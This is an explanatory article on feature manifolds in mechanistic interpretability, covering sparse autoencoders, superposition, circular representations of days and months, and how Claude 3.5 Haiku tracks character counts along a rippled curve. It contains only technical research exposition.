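# Feature manifolds and multidimensional features in Anthropic's interpretability research

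## Features as single directions and how dictionaries find them

A feature manifold is a continuous family of directions inside a neural network that together represent one variable, such as the number of characters already on a line of text. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that uses a trained network's internal numbers to work out what it computes. Most of Anthropic's work in this field assumes that a language model has a very large number of separate features, each a single direction, and that a method called dictionary learning can recover them. Since 2023, its researchers have also used the idea of feature manifolds to describe representations that don't fit this picture well.

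### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Anthropic's researchers describe them using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector begins the token's residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A layer's activation space is the space of the vectors that the model computes at that layer, one per token.

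The components that add to the stream are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads. An MLP works on each token separately. It takes weighted sums of the entries in the token's vector, passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and maps the results back into the stream. The units in the middle of the MLP are called neurons. Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token up to and including the current one. The dot product of query and key gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. This query-key (QK) part determines how much information the head takes from each token.

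The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies. It multiplies each token's stream by a value matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and sends the average through an output matrix into the current token's stream. The query-key and OV parts have separate weights, so researchers can study where a head attends without knowing what it copies. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it grows as the two line up, and rotating one of them can change which token the head attends to.

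### Directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features linearly, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it an explicit form. They call a representation "linear if features correspond to directions in activation space". Each feature *i* has a direction W<sub>i</sub>, and when several features are present with strengths x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the activation is the sum

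x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + …

Only the step from features to activation is linear here. Whether a text is in French, for example, is still a complicated function of its tokens. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the definition conflates two different claims, but it was the standard statement for two years.

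There are good reasons to expect something like the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions. A neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step, whereas other formats would generally require extra layers. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) considered another case stronger evidence. Li and colleagues had studied a language model trained on the board game Othello and found features of the board that did not seem to be directions. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then found a different way of describing the board under which they were directions, as the hypothesis had predicted despite the evidence at the time. The episode also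 shows how much the hypothesis leaves open to interpretation, since whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent more properties than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model uses directions that are almost perpendicular, whose number can grow exponentially with *n*. Features stored this way interfere with one another. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a feature present at strength 5 looks like the other feature at strength 0.5. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, such interference is rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of it.

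In the simplest experiment in *Toy Models*, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. This shows superposition in small networks with synthetic data, but *Toy Models* says it is unclear how far the result generalizes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) still takes the broader superposition hypothesis as a starting point and derives bounds on the number of features a layer can hold.

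### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and it tries to recover that list. Without the assumption that only a few directions are active at once, the problem has no unique solution, because there are far more unknown strengths than dimensions. Sparsity makes the problem tractable in practice, though solving it exactly is computationally hard. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a deliberately weak method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read. The SAE also scales to billions of examples and resembles one of the model's own MLP layers.

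An SAE is a network with two layers. Write *x* for the whole activation vector (no longer the strength of one feature). The encoder, a matrix W, produces a code with one number for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(xW)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder, a matrix D whose rows are the dictionary's directions, rebuilds the activation as zD. Training adjusts both matrices to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

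‖x − zD‖² + λ(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match. Real SAEs also have bias terms, which the formulas above leave out.

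For example, an activation space might have three dimensions and a dictionary with four entries: French (1, 0, 0), legal text (0, 1, 0), computer code (0, 0, 1) and poetry (−0.6, 0, 0.8). A French contract contains French at strength 3 and legal text at strength 2, so *x* = (3, 2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each direction, which gives (3, 2, 0, −1.8). ReLU then sets the negative value to zero, so *z* = (3, 2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0), which equals *x*, so the error is zero and the penalty is 5λ.

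The −1.8 is interference. Four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions, and here the poetry direction points partly away from the French one. If it pointed equally far toward French, the encoder would have given poetry a strength of 1.8 in a contract. A trained SAE guards against this error with learned encoder weights that differ from the decoder's and a bias for each entry that acts as a threshold.

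The same example shows a weakness of this loss. Suppose the dictionary has a fifth entry pointing along (3, 2, 0). A code that used this entry alone, at strength √13 or about 3.6, would also reconstruct the contract perfectly, with a penalty of only 3.6λ. Minimizing the loss therefore favors an entry for "French legal text" over the two features that actually made up the activation, provided such texts are common enough to justify a separate entry.

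A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for several layers at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version whose encoder sums contributions from every layer into one code, from which the decoder reconstructs every layer. A feature that persists through ten layers can then occupy one entry instead of ten near-copies, even if its direction changes between layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive snapshots of a model in training. However, each entry may combine fewer layers than this design suggests. *fmxcoders* (ICML 2026) reports that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive each entry of a standard crosscoder.

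### What the dictionaries found

The method is attractive because researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. They supply unlabeled activations and inspect the directions it finds. Bricken and colleagues tried it on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Many of the neurons responded to unrelated things. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary features were much easier to interpret. An annotator scored samples of both for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median sample from a dictionary feature scored 12, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The annotator was a co-author of the paper and the sample was small (162 features and neurons), but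 two automated scoring methods also scored the features higher.

Two further checks better test whether the features belong to the model. When the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations, it got mostly features for single words and others that made little sense, so the structure does not come from the text alone. Dictionaries for two transformers with different random seeds had similar features, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the closest-matching neurons. Replacing the MLP's activations with their reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are "in some fundamental sense" composed of features.

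In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether these findings held in a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code across several programming languages, but not to typos in English prose.

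Templeton and colleagues also intervened on these entries, which is stronger evidence than a list of matching examples. With the bridge entry held at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code-error entry held high, it produced an error message for a correct program. When that entry was held far below zero, it gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. The model's later layers therefore respond to these directions as their labels predict. However, about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and up to a third of the variance in the activations stayed unexplained.

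### Feature splitting and the right number of features

The researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, and the entries change with it. In the small transformer, a dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three for base64, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

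Some of the pieces reflect real distinctions. Of the three base64 entries, one favoured letters and another favoured digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. The digit entry helps predict the next character, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. From such cases, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would return and smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, the exact size of the dictionary would matter little.

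Nobody has shown that the splitting stops at such a set. A wide enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry, and it would then explain nothing. Anthropic's researchers raised this problem in their May 2023 update, before either of the *Monosemanticity* papers appeared. They wrote that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is", and asked how anyone could choose a dictionary large enough to catch every feature without breaking a true one into parts. They suggested defining features as the factorization of the activations that takes the least information to write down. A larger dictionary takes more information to store but permits sparser codes, so some intermediate size should minimize the total. On synthetic data with a known number of features, they were able to recover that number using this measure.

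The same signal in a real model would have been good evidence that there is a definite number of features to find. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead report the training loss, which fell smoothly as they used more computing power, with no sign of a natural stopping point. Later work also raised the suspicion that some families of split dictionary entries are pieces of one continuous curve.

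### Some features, or all of them

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, including on SAEs, separates two versions of the hypothesis in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), written in a personal capacity. The weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, which Smith calls atoms. The strong version holds that all or the vast majority of them are. The results above support the weak version well. They support the strong version much less, because finding many directions is little evidence about what else a network may contain.

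The two versions differ on what a missing dictionary entry means. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that many more features remained to be found. Olah used similar reasoning about San Francisco's coffee shops and street corners to infer that there were at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had resolved. Smith points out that the inference works only if a model has a separate direction for everything it represents. A model might instead combine existing directions. Templeton and colleagues give an example themselves: "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

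Smith's example has three colours and three shapes. Six directions, one for each colour and each shape, are enough to describe any coloured shape, but an oversized dictionary can learn a separate entry for each of the nine combinations, much as the fifth entry above represented the French contract. The larger dictionary would then describe the model less well.

Smith's other objection goes further, since it allows for knowledge that no direction represents. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and the reason for that preference need not be stored anywhere in the system. Smith also questions judging each dictionary entry by the texts that activate it. A loop counter inside some computation could be a good direction and still make no sense to someone who looks only at inputs and outputs.

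None of this affects the use of an SAE to find a particular concept and steer with it, because the weak version is enough for that. The strong version matters for a more ambitious plan, suggested in *Toy Models*, to list every feature in a model and check that each one is safe. That plan needs a complete list, and the evidence in the two *Monosemanticity* papers seems to support Smith's doubts about it. Smith's essay mostly doesn't address whether an atom has to be a single direction. In a footnote, Smith mentions that Olah had just proposed a broader view of linear representation and adds that most of the essay's arguments would still hold under it.

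## Olah's argument that a linear feature can have several dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues defined features as directions in 2022, they pointed readers to an appendix on multidimensional features but never published it. Anthropic's researchers returned to the topic in a small experiment in 2023 and in an essay by Chris Olah in 2024.

### A circle of features

The experiment grew out of a puzzle about image models. A curve in a picture can have any orientation, so the possible orientations form a circle. The article *Curve Detectors* describes a family of about ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that together span all orientations. Each neuron has a preferred orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from it. A network could instead store the angle in one neuron, or its sine and cosine in two.

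Olah and Josh Batson wanted to know whether networks should always break up a continuous variable in this way, and why. In "Feature Manifold Toy Model", a note in Anthropic's May 2023 update, they reused the small network from *Toy Models*, which squeezes a list of features into a few dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list. The original features were independent. Olah and Batson replaced them with a large number of features at equal distances around a circle. Each data point has a random angle θ and a strength *m*, and the feature at angle φ has the activation

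x<sub>φ</sub> = *m* cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ|/ℓ ≤ π/2, and 0 otherwise.

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to distinguish angles. At ℓ = 1, every feature within 90 degrees of θ is active, or half the circle. At ℓ = 0.1, only the features within 9 degrees are active, about 5% of them, and the network has to reproduce a narrow bump in the right place.

Olah and Batson varied ℓ to see how the network arranged the features. At the smallest ℓ, the network broke the circle into discrete pieces, although the data had no natural breaks. They called this emergent discretization and suggested that it might be "the thing we mean when we talk about features". If so, separate features could come from how a network handles a continuous variable, and need not correspond to separate things in the data.

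The evidence for this is thin. The note describes its results as extremely preliminary and warns that the discretization at the smallest ℓ may be an optimization failure, meaning that training missed the best solution. The pieces would then be a result of the training process and reveal little about the best way to store a circle. Olah's prediction about the shape of such curves has held up better. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) credit him with predicting ripples like the ones they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

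### Circles in real language models

A year later, Engels, Liao and colleagues at MIT (2024) found circular representations in real language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, they took the linear representation hypothesis to mean that every representation is a one-dimensional line, and looked for exceptions.

They first needed a test for multidimensional features, because any two ordinary features can be combined into a two-dimensional object. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent. A token's language splits into parts that are never active together, since a French token isn't also a German one. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

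Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the team turned them into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. In two dimensions, the mixture index is the largest share of points that lies in a narrow band around a single straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

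Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidate multidimensional features. If an SAE had only two entries for a two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active nearly every time the feature appeared, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE should therefore learn many entries with similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) later reported this for a plain circle, where SAEs slightly reduced their loss by using many entries, each active on a short stretch of it. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles that showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the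 twentieth century in order. Mistral 7B, an open model, had circles for days and months.

The scores helped to find these circles, but other clusters ranked higher. The final version of the study, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), ranks days 9th, years 15th and months 28th among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. Combining the scores differently moved months down to 105th. The team doesn't know why it found so few interpretable examples. There may be few of them, or most may have more than two dimensions.

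A circle could also be a by-product that the model never uses. To check, the team gave models 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

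In Mistral and Llama, the team then moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The team had fitted the circle to the task's own prompts, but the plane from the SAE clusters also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the balance between the old and new answers by 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens), compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. In layer 6, the SAE plane still shifted the balance by 2.32 logits, while the circle fitted to layer 8 had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the SAE had found something the model uses.

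### Two claims in one definition

The title of the 2024 paper called these circles nonlinear. Olah answered in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024 with an essay titled "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?" The essay separates two claims that the 2022 definition had combined: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah divides linearity into two requirements. Under *composition as addition*, the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations. Under *intensity as scaling*, when a feature is more strongly present, its representation is multiplied by a larger number.

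Olah considers the second claim, that features add and scale, much deeper because more depends on it. If some features are multidimensional, most interpretability work can adapt with little change and might even get easier. If features don't add and scale, it's "back to the drawing board", and researchers must reconsider questions such as how to think about a model's weights. They can study one feature at a time only if activations are sums of features, because a weight matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of its effects on each part.

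Both requirements restrict the shape of a feature manifold without fixing its number of dimensions. To add cleanly to other features, the manifold should be perpendicular to them, or nearly perpendicular under superposition. Olah notes that perpendicularity is sufficient but not necessary, and that the exact condition is more complicated.

Intensity as scaling is more restrictive. If Tuesday has the direction *d*, then Tuesday at strength *a* is the vector *a* × *d*. As *a* falls to zero, this vector shrinks along a ray toward the origin, as does the vector for every other point on the manifold. (A constant offset can move the zero point elsewhere.) Because moving along a ray changes the strength, the meaning can change only with the angle.

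If a model instead stored the day as a number along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Tuesday at 2, Tuesday at half strength would be the same vector as Monday at full strength. A circle around the origin avoids this ambiguity because each day has its own ray. The circles in GPT-2 seem to fit this description. Their first principal component roughly corresponds to strength, and the radius of the circle varies with it, so Engels and colleagues suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone.

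Olah's version of the hypothesis can be false of a trained network, because some networks do not represent a feature's intensity by scaling its vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, stored each position in the sequence at its own order of magnitude, so the length of a symbol's vector encoded its place in the sequence rather than how strongly it was present. Edits based on this scheme worked 83% and 87% of the time in these two networks, while edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position almost never worked. Networks with 512 or more units did have separate subspaces, so smaller networks may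 use magnitude because they lack room for separate subspaces.

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from linear probes, which read a property off an activation with a dot product, and from steering, where researchers add a vector to change a model's behavior. Olah's essay argues that these results, including the one about Othello, still hold if a linear feature can have several dimensions, even though both methods seem to depend on single directions. Someone who probes for Tuesday has already chosen one value, and the ray for that value behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. But no ray is more fundamental than the others, and if each one counted as a feature, a single circle would contain infinitely many.

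### One feature or several

Suppose that a model puts the seven days on a circle of radius 1, 51.4 degrees apart, with Tuesday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (0.623, 0.782). The point midway between them on the circle is (0.901, 0.434). Adding the two days' directions with a weight of 0.555 each gives exactly this point:

0.555 × (1, 0) + 0.555 × (0.623, 0.782) = (0.901, 0.434)

The weights are slightly more than a half because the straight line between two points on a circle runs inside the circle. Weights of exactly a half would give the same angle but a length of 0.90, which by Olah's definition is the same time of the week at slightly lower strength.

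Two one-dimensional features can therefore describe a point that belongs to neither day, so it is unclear why the curve should count as one feature. Olah accepts that any multidimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Continuity would be the reason to prefer a single feature. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the representation is continuous.

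Engels and colleagues added a test of this kind to their final version. In their earlier plots, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. For the new test, they gave Mistral 7B phrases for times very early or very late on a given day and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early times lay toward the previous day and the late times toward the next. However, they did not intervene on these in-between points. In the arithmetic prompts, moving the starting day had lost most of its effect by about layer 17, because the model had already copied the day to the final token. The model may therefore not use the in-between positions at layer 30.

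The continuity test also has a more basic weakness, which is that separate features can produce intermediate points too. A model with separate features for Tuesday and Wednesday could activate both at 0.555 for a phrase about midnight, which would give the same point as before. Even if the two directions were perpendicular, their sum would lie between them.

The order of the days is harder to explain with separate features. Superposition only requires feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, which doesn't explain why neighboring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues from such cases that the arrangement of dictionary entries carries information missing from their descriptions. It suggests that such structure is more likely to be everywhere than to be an occasional exception.

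Two papers from 2026 explain circles with one-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that ordered circles of months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* takes twelve month-related entries from a large SAE and applies PCA to their activation strengths, ignoring their directions. It still finds a manifold, which must come from the pattern of which entries are active together. But this second result would also fit a model that really had a continuous circle, because an SAE would cover the circle with overlapping entries, and neighboring entries would be active together in the same way.

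The interventions don't settle the matter either. Engels and colleagues also moved the starting day to points inside and outside the circle, where no real day lies, and found that Mistral's answer followed the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, and a separate linear readout for each of the seven days would also divide the plane into seven wedges. An operation that treats the curve as a whole, such as a rotation that shifts every value by the same amount, would be stronger evidence. Without such evidence, the choice between the two descriptions seems mostly a matter of convenience, and Gurnee and colleagues accept both for the curves they study.

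### Small components and linear readability

Nearby points on a manifold are nearly parallel, so they are hard to tell apart with a dot product. In the example, a readout along Tuesday's direction still gives 0.62 for Wednesday. Olah suspects that models may therefore embed a manifold in a more complicated way than its basic shape requires. A researcher who sees a clean circle in the first principal components might be wrong to dismiss the rest as noise, because the other components could keep the values at the right distances from one another.

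For instance, the model might also place the days on a second circle, in two further dimensions, where they go around twice as fast. If this circle had 20% of the variance, the similarity between neighboring days would drop from 0.62 to 0.8 × 0.623 + 0.2 × (−0.223), or about 0.45. Each new dimension would account for only a tenth of the variance in PCA, and someone who discarded both would conclude that neighboring days were more alike than they are. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a real case in which an earlier analysis had obscured the part of a manifold's structure that runs through the third principal component.

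Olah also considered a third requirement, that a linear function should recover a feature's strength up to some noise, but wasn't sure how to formalize it or whether it belonged in the definition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a similar notion. It distinguishes features whose presence and absence a flat boundary can separate from features whose value a dot product recovers to within a small error ε. With the second, stricter kind, one MLP layer can compute whether both features are present, or either, and the result is equally readable. With the first kind, the gap between positive and negative cases can be so small that no MLP can do this.

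### Unsettled definitions

Olah was "not at all confident" that any of these definitions would last, and recommended Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a book about how mathematical definitions change in response to counterexamples. The distinction between the two claims has lasted so far. Engels and colleagues changed their title, split the hypothesis into two parts, and now dispute only the claim that features are one-dimensional. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature manifold as Olah does, including all its scalings down to the origin.

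There is still no standard definition. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) starts from the 2022 wording and cites Olah's point that "feature" is not a simple notion. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is several claims about different mathematical objects. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds* defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, so an ordinary feature is a set with one member.

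*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* raises a problem for Olah's definition in particular. Its results suggest that some features encode a coordinate as a length along a direction, like the days numbered 1 to 7 above. Such features would conflict with intensity as scaling, or at least be an exception to it.

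## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, represents the character count along a curve. A length along one direction would seem the obvious way to store it, because the count is a plain number that grows in small increments. Their study, which Anthropic published in October 2025, follows the count from the first layer to the final prediction and tests several of the steps by intervening on them.

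### The task

Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. In the study's main example, the earlier lines suggest a limit of about 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but with its leading space and a full stop it would bring the line to 52 characters, so the right prediction is a newline, the character that ends a line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

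A person can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on a line, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It has to add up the token lengths since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't produced yet. To study these quantities, the team took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

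### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues started with a crosscoder of 10 million features and an attribution graph, a diagram of how dictionary features raise or lower one another on a given prompt. Two features active on the word "called" seemed to track position in the line, one responding to character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to 45 to 65. They then averaged every feature's activation at each count and found ten features that together cover counts from 1 to 150. At most counts two neighboring features are active, and features for higher counts have wider ranges. This is tiling, in which several dictionary features cover a manifold and each is active over its own stretch. They compare the features to place cells, neurons in mouse brains that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

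They then averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each of the 150 counts and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In this subspace, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

A linear probe would have missed this shape because it measures position along only one direction. Fitted after layer 1, such a probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5% of the variance. But a high R² doesn't mean the underlying shape is straight. Height rises steadily along the wire of a coiled spring, so a probe along the spring's axis would predict position on the wire with an R² of 1, even though the wire is coiled. The probe is also less precise than its R² suggests. If all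 counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, its typical error would be about five characters.

Two interventions show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. First, the team removed the activation's components along the curve's main directions at one early layer, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. Second, they changed the model's count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, at three early layers and on the last two tokens. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

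The ablation may also remove unrelated features, since a subspace found with PCA can contain them. The team considers this less likely here because the subspace is active on most tokens, which makes it hard for other features to share. The ablation's small effect on tokens other than newlines supports this.

### Why the curve ripples

The six dimensions are a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to tell apart, but would take 150 dimensions. A single direction would take only one, but the vector's length would then have to represent the count. Neighboring counts need a gap between them to stand out from noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before most components use them,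 which would squeeze the larger counts together. A curve in a few dimensions can keep the lengths similar and separate the counts by angle, but it needs extra bends to do this, which appear as ripples.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples with a calculation. They start with points on a circle and require each to be similar to its near neighbors and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with one dimension per point, but the best approximation in five dimensions keeps only the slowest waves around the circle, and a few slow waves cannot add up to a single narrow peak in similarity. The similarity therefore becomes negative at some distance from the peak and positive again farther out, an alternation known in signal processing as ringing. The same pattern emerged when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on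 either side and repelled the rest.

In Haiku, the average activations, the probes and the dictionary directions all show ringing. The probes' ringing also gets stronger as their peaks sharpen from layer 0 to layer 3, as the explanation predicts. The team's claim that rippled curves are optimal holds only for the pattern of similarity they assumed, which treats all counts alike. Haiku's features, however, cover wider ranges at higher counts.

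Gurnee and colleagues mention the vectors that GPT-2 learns for token positions as one of the earliest examples of similar ripples. The ripples that Olah had predicted also turned up in an image model, InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to find additional curve detectors in the gaps between the known neurons' orientations. Gurnee and colleagues credit Gorton with then observing ripples in how such detectors are arranged. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) later trained dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions. They concluded that InceptionV1's curve-detector neurons all read from one continuous curve, which contains faster waves as well as the basic circle.

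*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* found similar curves for colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and for years in GPT-2. In three dimensions, these curves resemble the seam of a baseball, as do the points in Gurnee and colleagues' simulation. The paper gives a different but compatible reason for the bends. A layer computes weighted sums of its input, and these sums can produce only a few functions of the value if the curve is a simple arc. Each additional dimension the curve bends into allows more functions, such as the value's square or cube.

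The same paper argues that distance along such a curve can be meaningful even when the curve bends a lot. If cosine similarity between nearby points depends only on how far apart their values are, the length of any stretch of the curve is proportional to the distance it covers in the values. Dates fit this well, with a correlation of 0.97. Years did not fit on a linear scale, because recent years lay farther apart than early ones. They fit with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. The researchers chose this scale after the linear one failed, so the result for years is weaker evidence for the theory.

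### Rotating one curve onto another

To compute how much room is left on a line, the model has to compare the character count with the line width. Newline tokens have their own curve, which represents the length of the line they end. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width. In the residual stream, the two sets of probes are only weakly aligned, with a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.25. The team then passed the probes through the query-key matrices of an attention head they had identified from the attribution graph. This raised the maximum to about 1 and aligned each count with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

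The head therefore rotates one curve onto the other at a small offset, and attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A single operation shifts the whole curve along itself, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for the circles of days. No matrix could do this to an arbitrary rippled curve, but one can do it to a combination of circles, and Haiku's curve is close to such a combination. The method wouldn't work for a count stored along a single direction, because the dot product would multiply the count by the width, and the score would keep growing instead of peaking where the two match.

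An invented example shows the arithmetic. Put both quantities on a circle at 2 degrees per character, so that 150 characters take up 300 degrees and no two counts coincide. A head with an offset of 5 rotates the count by a further 10 degrees. For a line width of 50, the score of count *i* is then

cos(2° × (*i* + 5 − 50))

Count 45 scores 1, as it should, but count 30 still scores 0.87, because the circle turns too slowly to separate them. A second circle that turns five times as fast, at 10 degrees per character, helps if the head averages the two scores:

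| Count | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The peak is now much narrower, and count 30 has dropped to 0. But the fast circle makes exactly one full turn between counts 9 and 45, so count 9 gets a falsely high value of 0.65, which is another example of ringing. Adding circles at other speeds could reduce the ringing but would require more dimensions.

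The softmax suppresses much of the echo. Suppose the head multiplies its scores by 20, and the other tokens together have the same weight in the softmax as one token with a multiplied score of 16. The newline then gets 98% of the attention at count 45 and only 5% at count 9. If the head used only the slow circle, the newline would still get 79% at count 30.

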